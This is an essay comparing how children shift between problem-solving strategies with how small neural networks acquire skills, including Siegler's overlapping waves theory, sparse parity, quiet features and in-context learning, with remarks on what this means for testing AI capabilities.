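Suppose that on some problem, counting from one has a strength of 6, retrieval has 3, and a newly discovered min strategy has 1, all from novelty points. Suppose also that the strongest association is 0.4, for the correct answer, and the confidence criterion is 0.5. No retrieved answer can meet the criterion, so whenever the simulation picks retrieval, it has to pick again. It ends up counting from one on 6/7 of trials (86%) and using the min strategy on the other 14%.

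Now suppose that practice raises the correct association to 0.8, so retrieval produces an answer 80% of the time when the simulation picks it. Its effective weight is then 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, compared with 7 for the two counting methods together, and it produces 2.4/9.4 of the answers, or about 26%. Success also raises retrieval's strength. If that strength rises from 3 to 12, retrieval's share of the answers becomes 9.6/16.6, or about 58%.

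In this example, the association grows gradually, but the share of answers from memory jumps from zero to about 18% when the association passes 0.5. Later versions draw the criterion at random each time, which spreads the change out. So even in a theory of competing strategies, whether a method appears suddenly can depend on a detail such as how the learner decides that an answer is good enough.

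The simulation learns by strengthening the association between a problem and whatever answer it states, and by updating its record of the method it used. Each time it solves 3 + 5 by counting and gets 8, it strengthens the link between that problem and 8. The more accurately it counts, the sooner its associations for a problem concentrate on one answer and retrieval replaces counting.

In one run of a multiplication version, the simulation got 8 of its first 10 answers to 8 × 9 wrong. But its backup method, repeated addition, produced 72 more often than any other single answer, so the association with 72 gradually became the strongest. By the end of the learning phase, the simulation gave the right answer 99% of the time.

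Some evidence from children fits this account. Children who carry out backup methods accurately also tend to be good at retrieving answers, although that might only mean that some children are better at arithmetic in general. The kinds of mistakes they make are stronger evidence. A child who works out 8 × 4 by repeated addition may add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or slip while adding and get 33. When children answer from memory, their most common mistakes are of the same kinds, as they would be if the children had memorised their own earlier errors.

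The simulation also learns to match methods to problems. Counting from one takes ten counts for both 9 + 1 and 5 + 5, while the min strategy takes one count for 9 + 1 and five for 5 + 5. But young children find it harder to count on from a number like 5 than to start from 1. If a child makes a mistake on 2% of counts when starting from 1 and on 5% when starting elsewhere, counting from one fails 18% of the time on either problem. The min strategy fails 5% of the time on 9 + 1 but 23% on 5 + 5, where the older method is therefore more accurate. Children do use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 and count from one more on 5 + 5. A learner can therefore have good reason to keep an old method after discovering one that is better overall.

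### Where new methods come from

The 1988 simulation chose between methods but could not invent one, as Siegler acknowledged. *SCADS*, a simulation that Shrager and Siegler published in 1998, adds a component that proposes new methods and another that rejects flawed ones. It discovers the same methods as children, in the same order. Like children, it applies a new method narrowly at first and more widely after it encounters challenging problems.

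Hansen and colleagues object that SCADS changes its mixture of methods much faster than the children did. They also ask how a child who is still learning to add could already know enough to reject flawed methods. Their own simulation stores no complete methods. It uses reinforcement learning to learn only which step to take next, such as raising another finger or recalling a number, and it starts with a bias towards steps familiar from counting. Its behaviour still falls into recognisable patterns like the sum and min strategies, whose shares change gradually. It makes mistakes on 13.4% of trials, close to the children's 15%. But it has not yet been tried on problems like 24 + 3, so it doesn't explain the most dramatic change in the children's data.

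On 13% of its trials, this simulation recalled the larger number and then continued as in the sum strategy. Psychologists hadn't reported this hybrid in children, but under the original coding rules they would have recorded it as the ordinary sum strategy. So the number of strategies a learner seems to have depends partly on the observer's categories. A tester sorting a language model's attempts by method would face the same problem.

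### The overlapping waves theory

Siegler set out the general theory in his 1996 book *Emerging Minds*. When how often a child uses each method is plotted against age or experience, each method's curve can rise and fall like a wave, and several waves overlap at any one time. According to a summary of his research in the grant database Grantome, development involves both new ways of thinking and changes in how often people use existing ones. The theory therefore allows for discrete discoveries, but holds that they don't immediately displace older methods. *Learning in Waves*, in Science News, notes that children often return to older methods for a while after finding better ones.

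Lindberg, Linkersdörfer and colleagues (2013), in *Individual Differences in Children's Early Strategy Behavior in Arithmetic Tasks*, gave 73 German first graders 42 sums and sorted their methods into four categories: recalling the answer, counting, breaking the problem into easier parts, and a leftover category for guesses and unclear cases. All 73 children used at least two categories on simple additions such as 3 + 2, and 63 did on harder ones such as 8 + 7. The leftover category inflates these counts somewhat, since a child who always counted but guessed once would appear to use two methods.

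The mix of methods can change a lot within a year. Lindberg and colleagues cite a study by Lemaire and Siegler in which second graders learning multiplication went from retrieving 38% of answers to retrieving 92% over the school year. Old methods can also last a long time. In another study they cite, by Imbo and Vandierendonck, sixth graders still used counting on 18% of single-digit additions.

Such percentages describe groups, and a group can change gradually even if each member changes all at once, so a proper test has to follow individuals. Van der Ven, Boom and colleagues did this in *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012), testing 98 children weekly for eight weeks as they learned single-digit multiplication. Their statistical model of each child's starting point and rate of change confirmed the overlapping waves. Children's progress in their choice of methods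 was closely related to their progress in accuracy. Working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, predicted both.

de Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, explain how this kind of model works. It places the strategies in order, from least to most advanced, and gives each child an ability θ that researchers can't observe directly. Each strategy k above the lowest has a threshold b_k, and

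P(strategy k or a more advanced one) = Φ(θ − b_k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability of using exactly strategy k is this value minus the corresponding value for the next strategy up.

With three strategies and thresholds at 0 and 2, for example, a child with ability θ = 0 uses the lowest strategy on 50% of trials, the middle one on 48% and the best on 2%. At θ = 1 the shares are 16%, 68% and 16%, and at θ = 2 they are 2%, 48% and 50%. As ability increases in equal steps, use of the middle strategy rises and then falls, while use of the best one rises by 14 percentage points and then by 34.

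de Bordes and colleagues applied the model to 66 Dutch children, about 11 years old, who had to work out which way the last gear in a chain would turn when the first turned clockwise. Some children traced the push from gear to gear with their eyes or hands. Others labelled each gear in turn as going left or right, or noticed that every second gear turns the same way. A few simply counted the gears: if the number is even, the first and last turn in opposite directions. Each child did 30 trials and explained the method used after every three. Tracing was associated with correct answers on 73% of trials, labelling on 86%, and the last two methods on 94%.

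This study supports the theory only weakly. The model at first fitted the data poorly, and the researchers had to discard one of the ten sets of answers and allow two others to be correlated. One standard measure of misfit then fell from 0.111 to 0.076, still above the 0.05 they had set as the limit for a good fit. Only six children used the counting rule. The model also assumes that the strategies come in a fixed order, so, as de Bordes and colleagues admit, it can't strictly test that order. But the model could have shown less overlap. If children had moved from one strategy to the next in discrete steps, one strategy would have dominated at nearly every level of ability. Instead, at one high level the three most advanced strategies were almost equally likely.

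Individual children also moved in different directions. The average child's ability rose by 0.134 units between one set of answers and the next, but the rate of change varied between children with a standard deviation of about 0.25 (a variance of 0.062). If the rates followed a normal distribution, roughly three children in ten were moving towards less advanced strategies during the session. A forecast based on the average would have been wrong about the direction for those children.

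Children can also use a wider mix of methods as they get older. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun studied sums such as 34 + 68. Third and fifth graders used the same nine strategies as groups, but individual third graders tended to rely on one or two, while individual fifth graders used more of them. The older children were also better at arithmetic when Lemaire and Brun compared only each child's favourite strategy, so some of their advantage came from carrying out a familiar method more skilfully, which a count of how often children use each method would not show.

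## What precedes change in children, and when change is sudden

If a child already has a better method but rarely uses it, an attentive observer might notice it before the child's scores improve. Psychologists have looked for early signs in children's gestures, the number of methods they use and how quickly they answer. These signs often precede improvement but don't reliably predict it. There is also evidence that children sometimes jump from one way of thinking to another, which would leave few early signs for an observer to find.

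### When hands and words disagree

In the 1980s Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow asked children aged 5 to 8 to explain their answers to Piaget's conservation tasks. After watching the experimenter pour water from a tall glass into a dish, one child said that the dish was lower than the glass, but used her hands to show that it was wider. Psychologists call this a *gesture-speech mismatch*. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) reports that children who often produced mismatches were more likely to benefit from a lesson than children who rarely did.

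A 1988 study found the same pattern in 9- and 10-year-olds solving problems such as 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4. One child said "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4" while pointing at all four numbers, so the child's words and gestures showed two different methods, both wrong. No child solved any of the problems before the lesson, which explained that the two sides of an equation must be equal. Afterwards the researchers tested the children on addition and on similar multiplication problems.

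Of the 37 children in *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?* (Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow, 1992), 13 had produced mismatches in at least half of their explanations. Eight of those 13 (62%) passed both tests, compared with six of the other 24 (25%). As a forecast, the sign therefore missed six of the 14 children who learned and gave a false alarm for five of the 23 who did not. It was right about 26 of the 37 children, while predicting that nobody would learn would have been right about 23.

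That is a modest improvement, but every child had scored zero beforehand, so no one could have predicted from the scores alone which children were about to learn.

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues tested whether children consider the second method while solving the problem or only make it up while explaining themselves. They had children solve problems while remembering a list of words. Children with many mismatches and children with few both got almost every problem wrong, but those with many mismatches remembered fewer words. Solving the problems apparently took them more effort, as it should if they were weighing two methods.

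Alibali and Goldin-Meadow then followed fourth graders through a series of lessons. Children typically began with one wrong method, went through a period of mismatches, and settled on one right method. Before the lessons, the 35 children with many mismatches averaged 3.4 methods each, compared with 2.1 for the other 23. Nearly all the extra methods appeared only in gesture. *Modelling Learning Using Evidence from Speech and Gesture* (Alibali and Goldin-Meadow, 1993) concludes that children can first express a new method only with their hands, and later learn to put it into words.

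Children don't always progress after a period of mismatches. Church followed children for several months without teaching them, and many went back to a single wrong explanation. A mismatch seems to show that a child's thinking is unstable, and Goldin-Meadow and colleagues argue that the outcome then depends on what the child is taught.

The sign also failed outright in a 1991 study by Stone, Webb and Mahootian, who gave 15-year-olds a task about what makes a rod bend. Perry and colleagues attribute the failure to how the study scored explanations and the kind of lesson it used. Stone and colleagues left out explanations without meaningful gestures, which removed many cases where a child had expressed only one idea. When Perry and colleagues scored their own 1988 data that way, the gap shrank to 53% against 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found that mismatches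 did not predict who would benefit from learning a step-by-step procedure. That kind of lesson helped children with and without mismatches about equally, and almost no one could apply the procedure to multiplication.

The defence is partly convincing, because Perry and colleagues chose their scoring rule before the failed study. But the result is still fragile, because it comes from 37 children and disappears under a reasonable alternative rule.

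### Variety as a predictor

Mismatches are one form of variety. In a 1995 study, Siegler looked at another, the number of different explanations a child gives across a series of problems. The 5-year-olds had to say whether a row still had the same number of objects after the experimenter spread it out or squeezed it together. Some children only heard whether their answers were right, while others also had to explain an answer. Children who had given more kinds of explanation beforehand tended to learn more.

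Such results are easy to misread without children's starting scores. Earlier researchers had often classed children as "in transition" if they got some conservation problems right, and had found that these children did better after training. As Goldin-Meadow and colleagues recount, Brainerd pointed out in 1977 that these children had also scored higher before training. A child who goes from 40% to 70% finishes ahead of one who goes from 0% to 30%, but both gain 30 points. When Brainerd reanalysed the data by gain, the advantage disappeared.

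*How Children Change Their Minds* (Alibali, 1999) avoided this problem by studying 143 third and fourth graders who had each got all six equation problems wrong. They used an average of 2.5 methods each. One group then received no help, and children in another only heard whether their answers were right. The other three groups also got a lesson on the principle, an analogy with a see-saw, or a procedure to follow. The five groups' average scores afterwards were 0%, 1%, 11%, 30% and 58%. Neither the number of methods nor the number of mismatches predicted who would learn, though Alibali cautions that so little learning in most groups could have hidden a real relationship.

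Children who used more methods were more likely to drop at least one. This fits the idea that learners first widen their range of methods and then narrow it, but the correlation is partly automatic, since a child with four methods has more to drop than a child with one.

### Using a method before reporting it

Siegler and Elsbeth Stern found a much closer link between an early sign and a later change. They gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which a child can answer immediately by noticing that the fives cancel. Of the 39 children, 31 did not use this shortcut in the first session and continued for eight weekly sessions in all. In four sessions, one group saw only problems that the shortcut could solve, while the other also saw problems such as 18 + 5 − 3.

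A child who answered within four seconds, without any visible calculation, had almost certainly not added and subtracted. When children answered this way but said they had added and subtracted, Siegler and Stern counted the trial as unconscious use of the shortcut. Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported it (Siegler, 2006, *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*). In the group that saw only shortcut problems, children used it unconsciously on 80% of the three trials just before the first report, compared with 9% of trials in the whole experiment.

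So the sign was absent in about one child in ten, and it also came late. In the group with only shortcut problems, 80% of children reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it, according to Siegler and Stern. A fast answer and a false report can't prove that a child was unaware of the shortcut, because some children may have thought they were supposed to calculate. Either way, an observer who relied on the children's explanations would have noticed the new method later than one who timed their answers.

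The discovery was abrupt. Children took an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before they first used the shortcut unconsciously, and less than 3 seconds on that trial. Yet at the start of the session after they had first reported it, fewer than 35% used it on any of the first four trials. By the end of that session, over 90% were using it again. The children therefore discovered the shortcut in a single step, as the discrete-skill picture suggests, but then alternated between it and older methods, as the overlapping-strategies picture suggests.

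Siegler and Araya reproduced this pattern with an extended version of the SCADS simulation that has only two methods, full calculation and the shortcut. With practice, the shortcut interrupts the calculation earlier and earlier, and these interruptions produce what had looked like three further methods. The simulation can report a method only when its number of uses multiplied by its average duration passes a threshold. In this theory, a faster method therefore stays hidden for more uses. If the threshold were 10, the simulation could report a 12-second calculation after one use, but a 3-second shortcut only after four.

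### The balance scale

The best-known case for sudden change comes from a balance scale with evenly spaced pegs on both arms. The experimenter puts weights on the pegs and asks the child which side will go down. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products. Three weights on the second peg to the left give 6, and two weights on the fourth peg to the right give 8, so the right side goes down.

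In 1976 Siegler described four rules that children might follow on balance-scale problems. Children using Rule I consider only the weights. Those using Rule II also consider distance, but only when the weights are equal. Children using Rule III always consider both, but have no consistent way to decide when one side has more weight and the other more distance. Those using Rule IV correctly multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

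Each rule produces its own pattern of right and wrong answers. When equal weights sit at unequal distances, for example, a child using Rule I predicts that the scale will balance, while a child using Rule II answers correctly. Siegler could therefore infer a child's rule from their answers to a set of well-chosen problems, a technique called *rule assessment*. Most children who had not mastered the task seemed to apply one rule consistently. Development on this task looks much more step-like than development in arithmetic, which Siegler studied later.

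Even so, the children's answers did not show how ready they were to learn a better rule. Many 5-year-olds and 8-year-olds used Rule I, but the 8-year-olds were more likely to move to a better rule when taught. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues report that the older children's head movements suggested they had noticed the distances, and a follow-up experiment confirmed it. The younger children had noticed only the weights.

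### What would count as a real jump

Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed stricter criteria in 1992. They used *catastrophe theory*, a branch of mathematics that describes how a smooth change in conditions can cause a jump in behaviour. Its simplest useful case here is the *cusp* model, which one can write as

dx/dt = a + bx − x³

Let x be how strongly a child favours the new rule over the old one, so that x is negative when the child favours the old rule. Let a be how strongly the child's experience, or the problem at hand, favours the new rule. The value of b determines whether a jump is possible.

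If b = 3 and a rises slowly from −3, x creeps up from about −2.1 to −1. When a passes 2, the state based on the old rule stops being stable, and x jumps to 2. If a then falls, x stays positive and doesn't jump back until a drops below −2. Between −2 and 2, both rules are stable, and which one the child uses depends on whether a rose or fell into that range. This dependence is called *hysteresis*. If b is zero or negative, x changes smoothly, without jumps or hysteresis.

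A real jump should therefore leave several traces:

- scores fall into two clusters;
- few children score in between;
- children switch to the new rule at a different point from the one at which they switch back.

The model also predicts more variable behaviour near the jump. This complicates the evidence on early signs, because both accounts predict more variety before a change. Alibali makes the related point that, in theories of this kind, variability accompanies a change but doesn't cause it.

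Brenda Jansen and van der Maas tested these criteria on the step from Rule I to Rule II. They first replaced rule assessment, which assigns each child to the nearest rule, with latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of children with similar answer patterns. They found groups that matched some of Siegler's rules. In a 2001 study, they used problems with equal weights and increased the difference in distance from one problem to the next, then decreased it. They reported two clusters of scores with few in between. They also reported some signs of hysteresis, in that children kept using distance at differences that had been too small to make them start using it.

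Clusters of test scores are weaker evidence of sudden change than they may seem. If every child changed gradually over two weeks, but at different times within a two-year period, a test on any one day would find only about 2% of them partway through. The scores would form two clusters with very little in between, even though no child had changed suddenly.

Hysteresis is harder to explain away, but learning during the test might produce it. A child who discovers on the sixth problem that distance matters will probably still know it on the tenth.

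### Networks that learn smoothly but look staged

James McClelland trained a small neural network on the balance scale. Alibali describes how gradual changes in the network's connections produced long periods of stability with rapid change between them. An observer who recorded only which rule best matched the network's answers could mistake these periods of rapid change for sudden shifts. Later work, such as Thomas et al. (2009), has used similar networks to study differences between children on the balance scale and on conservation.

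In 2007 Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues, who supported real jumps, objected that such networks failed to reproduce the rules found in children's answers. Schapiro and McClelland replied in 2009 with a network whose responses varied randomly and which kept learning from its own answers during the test. It showed the same signs of a jump that Jansen and van der Maas had found in children, including hysteresis. A few children changed more sharply than the network, but Schapiro and McClelland could explain nearly all the data without a discontinuity.

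The reply weakens the case for jumps, although it doesn't show that children learn as the network does. The two sides disagree about whether a learner can stop halfway, but in the cusp model, too, a smooth underlying change produces the jump. Even a real jump in behaviour would therefore not show that the learner had acquired an indivisible skill at that moment.

### A change after one piece of feedback

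Siegler's theory emphasises gradual change, but he also helped produce one of the clearest examples of sudden change. Young children tend to exaggerate the differences between small numbers and compress those between large ones. In *Representational change and children's numerical estimation*, Opfer and Siegler selected second graders who relied on this immature representation when estimating the size of numbers up to 1,000, and gave them feedback. Many changed abruptly, often after a single correction, and their estimates improved across the whole range. Feedback worked best on numbers where the mature and immature representations differed most.

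The children seem to have replaced an entire representation. If they had been correcting one number at a time, improvement should have spread slowly from the number they got feedback on. The result is good evidence against the view that all cognitive change is piecemeal. But the study was designed to examine how children leave an immature representation, and it selected children who relied on one. It doesn't show how common such abrupt changes are among children who already mix several methods.

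Alibali's results suggest that this selection matters. Gradual change was the most common kind in that study, but many children changed methods abruptly, especially those who started with little variety or had learned a specific procedure. A learner has less reason to keep a method after discovering that it is wrong, whereas the old methods in the arithmetic studies still gave right answers, if slowly.

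Some apparently abrupt changes may also reflect the limits of the test. With six problems, a child had at most twelve chances to reveal a method, six in speech and six in gesture. Alibali calculates that a child with two methods would have only a 0.0002 probability of never revealing one of them, which assumes the child uses both equally often (0.5^12 ≈ 0.0002). A method used on only 5% of occasions would be missed 54% of the time (0.95^12). If it then became the child's main method, it would look new.

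### How far the comparison with machines holds

None of this shows that AI models learn as children do. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to use large pretrained models as models of human thinking. It concludes that similar behaviour alone does not establish a similar mechanism, and that claims about similar development need particular caution.

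Much of the evidence about children rests on their own explanations. Many language models also write out reasoning before they answer, but as Shah and colleagues note, this text can misrepresent what determined the answer. Children's explanations can be wrong too, as the shortcut study showed, but the researchers in that study could check them against solution times. For a model, the nearest equivalent to solution time is the length of its written reasoning, and a longer text doesn't necessarily mean a different method. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which could serve as a second source of evidence, as gesture does for children. But it may not work the same way, because the parts of a network don't correspond neatly to psychological concepts.

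Siegler and Stern followed the same children for eight weeks. Checkpoints from a single training run match that design better than a comparison of small and large AI models, which are separate learners. Checkpoints also have one advantage over children, because a tester can give a saved model thousands of problems without changing its parameters. Children learn from being tested, which makes hysteresis hard to interpret in them.

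Methods can compete without the learner consciously choosing between them. Siegler's simulations select between methods without any deliberate decision, and most children in the shortcut study used the new method before they could report it. A child can also decide to try something new, and it is doubtful that a model does anything comparable, but this difference matters less than one might expect.

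The difference in data is more serious. Children can change their approach after one correction or a few dozen problems, and they learn by interacting with people and objects. Shah and colleagues point out that a language model's training data differ from a child's experience in quantity, type and order. Internet text also contains the methods of millions of people, so a model that solves the same problem in several ways may be reproducing differences between writers. A child's mix of methods is more likely to reflect the child's own discovery and practice, so the two mixes could look alike but change for different reasons.

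The lessons about measurement apply directly to machines. Learners who all score zero can still differ, a short test can miss a rare method, and two clusters of scores don't prove a sudden change. The claims about learning are only hypotheses when applied to machines. A model with several methods may be closer to improving than one with a single method, a new method may show up internally before it appears in the model's explanations, and narrow training may produce more abrupt change.

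Similar learning curves can't confirm any of these hypotheses, because they are only correlations, as Shah and colleagues argue. Researchers would have to change the training and see whether development changes as predicted. To test the first hypothesis, they could take two checkpoints with the same low score, one that uses several methods and one that uses only one. They would then give both the same further training and see which improves more.

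## Experiments on small networks

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can easily change how one trains and check whether it develops differently. They can train hundreds of copies from different random starting points, save checkpoints whenever they like, and move parts of one copy into another. They also choose artificial tasks, such as adding numbers, for which they know every step of a correct solution. This lets them look for those steps inside the network and design tests on which two methods give different answers. Researchers could not do this as thoroughly for browser exploits, because nobody can list in advance all the ways of writing one.

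### Many steps under one smooth curve

The clearest evidence for discrete steps comes from an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues built to fit their theory of quanta. It extends *sparse parity*, in which a network receives a string of zeros and ones and must learn to predict whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even, without being given the positions. In *multitask sparse parity*, the string begins with control bits that select one of many subtasks, each with its own relevant positions.

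In the string 010 101101, the control bits, 010, select the second subtask. If that subtask depends on positions 1, 3 and 4 of the remaining bits, the relevant bits are 1, 1 and 1. Their sum is odd, so the answer is 1. Control bits of 100 would select the first subtask instead. If that subtask depends on positions 2, 3 and 6, the relevant bits are 0, 1 and 1. Their sum is even, so the answer would be 0.

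Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each of which depended on three of 100 positions. The first subtask came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. With more data or more parameters, the networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when network size varied than when the amount of data varied, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

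The experiment shows that many abrupt improvements can add up to a smooth scaling law. But the researchers built both the separate skills and their power-law frequencies into the data, so the experiment can't show that natural text contains either.

### Gradual growth beneath a step

Even in this task, the steps are less discrete than they look. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, describe each skill by its strength, r, which runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully learned). In their simplified network, the strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, one for each layer. Each number grows faster when the other is larger, so a weak skill grows slowly at first and then accelerates:

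r(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) × e^(−c p T))

Here T is training time, r₀ is the initial strength, p is how often the skill is used, and c is a constant that depends mainly on the learning rate. The result is an S-shaped curve.

A skill that starts at a strength of 0.001 takes 4.7 units of time to reach 0.1 and 9.1 units to reach 0.9, where one unit is 1/(cp). Almost all the visible improvement therefore happens within one doubling of training time. Scaling graphs usually have a logarithmic axis that covers many doublings, so this rise looks like a step on them. For a skill used a tenth as often, every stage takes ten times as long.

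Nam and colleagues compared the formula with a real two-layer network learning five subtasks. A real network must first learn which bits matter, so the researchers slowed the formula by a factor of 22 to match a network learning a single subtask. With no further adjustment, it predicted when the network would learn the other skills. The network learned the skills in order of frequency, as the quanta theory predicts, but each existed in a weak form long before it was useful.

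Researchers had already found hidden growth of this kind in the single-task version. Sparse parity seems to offer a learner no partial credit. If positions 1, 3 and 4 matter, a rule that uses only positions 1 and 3 is right half the time, no better than guessing, because the bit at position 4 is equally likely to change the answer or leave it unchanged. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions. If a network tried them more or less at random until it found the right one, a tester would have nothing to observe beforehand.

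*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that the networks it studied don't learn by random search. A random search sometimes succeeds on an early guess, but none of a million training runs did. Widening the network should speed up a random search by testing more guesses at once, but beyond a certain width it stopped helping. The time a network needed to learn depended much more on its starting weights than on the order of the examples.

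Barak and colleagues' explanation is that the relevant positions receive a slightly different push from the first training step, and training steadily amplifies the difference. While accuracy stayed flat, the largest change in any weight since the start kept growing, and the pattern of growth distinguished real learning from training on random labels. They also proved that, for an idealised network, when three or more positions matter and the input is long, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before the network solves the task. A tester measuring only accuracy during that time would see almost no sign of the progress the network was making.

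With small training sets, Barak and colleagues also observed *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Here too, the network may have been making gradual progress while its score on new examples stayed flat, even though grokking can look like a sudden discovery.

### Features that form before the score moves

A change in weights shows that something is happening, but not what the network is learning. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for specific intermediate results. They trained small transformers, which have the same basic design as large language models, on ten tasks with known algorithms. On six, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training budgets and then fell quickly.

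Naidu and colleagues tested whether they could read intermediate results, such as whether to carry a 1 when adding binary numbers, from a network's internal activity. They used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on 10,000 examples. Some information about the input is readable even in a network with random weights, so they compared each finding with a probe of such a network. In four tasks, including addition and multiplication, useful intermediate results became readable while the loss was still nearly flat. The paper calls them *quiet features*.

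They then removed each feature by deleting the direction in the network's activity that the probe had used, and compared this with deleting a random direction. The table shows the test loss in each case.

| Task | Feature | Intact network | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | below 0.0001 | 0.031 | below 0.0001 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
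| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | below 0.0001 | 0.789 | below 0.0001 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search of a graph | Points waiting to be explored | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Most of the removals damaged performance, so the networks were using those features. In 16-bit addition, however, removing the next bit of the first number had no effect even though the probe could read it, so a network doesn't necessarily use every feature that a probe can read.

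The experiment also doesn't show that the early versions of the features caused the later improvement. The intact networks in the table had almost no loss, so the researchers removed the features after the networks had learned the tasks. Naidu and colleagues also found that many quiet features again became harder to read after the loss fell, perhaps because the networks had replaced them.

Networks do not always learn the parts of a skill in the order a person would expect. Naidu and colleagues found that some features appeared at about the same time as the features they depend on. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers learning arithmetic often acquire the parts of the task in parallel or in reverse order, such as getting the higher digits right before the lower ones. A tester who waits for the supposed prerequisites of a dangerous capability could therefore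 be looking for the wrong warning sign.

These results are evidence that a network can be learning while its score stays flat. A single method that grows gradually would produce the same results, so they are not yet evidence for competing strategies.

### Competing circles

Signs of competition appear in *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 makes 11. Earlier researchers had found that networks solve this task by arranging the numbers in a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. With 59 numbers, 29 different circles work. In one, consecutive numbers sit next to each other, and in another they sit two places apart.

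*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) found weak traces of all the circles in a network's random starting weights, but only three to five remained after training. The correlation between a circle's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. When the researchers made an arbitrary circle much stronger than the rest at the start, it nearly always survived. Yet some circles that began with almost no strength recovered, so initial strength doesn't fully determine which circles survive.

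The competition arises from *weight decay*, a training setting that continually shrinks every weight, so a circle fades unless training keeps rebuilding it. Without weight decay, all the circles survived, but the network failed on new sums. More circles survived when the network had more dimensions in which to represent each number.

Ding and colleagues first tried to describe the circles with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In those equations, the effect of one species on another depends on the product of their numbers. The equations fitted the data almost perfectly but had so many adjustable terms that the trajectories computed from them soon went wrong. A simpler set of equations worked better:

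dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij x_j + b_i

Here x_i is the strength of circle i, and a_ij is the effect of circle j on it. Circle j suppresses circle i when a_ij is negative and helps it when a_ij is positive. The fitted equations included both negative and positive values of a_ij.

The surviving circles also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle, the network couldn't do the task. With two, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. The circles are more like several versions of one method, whose answers the network combines, than like a child's different ways of adding. The experiment shows that alternatives can coexist and compete inside a network, but it doesn't show a better method gradually displacing a worse one.

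### A method that appears and then fades

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a case much closer to the overlapping-strategies picture. *In-context learning* means using examples in the input to answer a new question, without changing the network's parameters. The paper investigates why this ability can emerge during training and later disappear.

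One experiment trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of three images of handwritten characters. The first two images were each followed by a label, and the third, the query, came from the same class as one of them. The network had to give the query's label. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

The network could solve this by in-context learning, which means finding the earlier image that resembles the query and copying the label beside it. It could also memorise the labels. In the end it combined parts of both strategies, using what it had memorised to work out which of the two labels in the sequence belonged to the query, then copying that label. Singh and colleagues call this "context-constrained in-weights learning", shortened here to "the hybrid".

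Both methods give the right answer on ordinary sequences, so the normal score can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore swapped the labels. If the network had learned that character X has label 24 and Y has 25, they showed it X with 25 and Y with 24, then tested it on X. In-context learning gives 25, while the hybrid gives 24.

At first the network relied mostly on in-context learning. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, it used both in-context learning and the hybrid method, shifting steadily towards the hybrid. By the end it consistently gave the hybrid's answer. Plotted over time, the two methods look much like the overlapping waves that Siegler described in children, although here the method learned faster was the one that disappeared.

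### How the competitors share their parts

Both methods rely on attention heads, components that move information from one position in the sequence to another. For in-context learning, heads in the first layer attach information about each image to the label that follows it. Heads in the second layer then find the label whose attached image resembles the query and copy it to the output.

The hybrid uses the second layer in almost the same way, but the heads in the first layer now attend to each label itself instead of the image before it. Singh and colleagues think these heads turn each label into a representation of its typical character, which the second layer can compare with the query.

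To test this, they took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced the second layer in each with the one from the end of the run. This made little difference to the network's behaviour for checkpoints after the earliest phase. When they froze the first layer at some checkpoint, the shift between methods stopped there. The two methods therefore share the second layer and compete for the first.

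This sharing also explains why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network made little progress for a long time. But it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer that the ordinary run had ended with. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained on data that only the hybrid could solve. Layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million training sequences still allowed in-context learning to develop, while earlier and later ones did not.

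This help ends once the hybrid has fully formed. After that, switching the network to ordinary sequences no longer made in-context learning appear, even though that strategy would also have worked on them. Singh and colleagues call this combination of cooperation and competition *coopetition*, a term from game theory.

They also built a minimal model with no sequences or images, only four lists of numbers. List a stands for the first-layer setting that in-context learning needs, d for the setting that the hybrid needs, and b and c for the shared second layer. In-context learning works when a, b and c are all right, and the hybrid works when d, b and c are. If L₁ and L₂ are the errors of the two methods, training minimises

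loss = (L₁ + μ) × L₂ + α × size(a)² × size(d)²

Because the first part is a product, a low error in either method lowers the loss. The constant μ slightly handicaps in-context learning by leaving some loss even when L₁ is zero. The last term, with strength α, penalises the network for keeping both first-layer settings.

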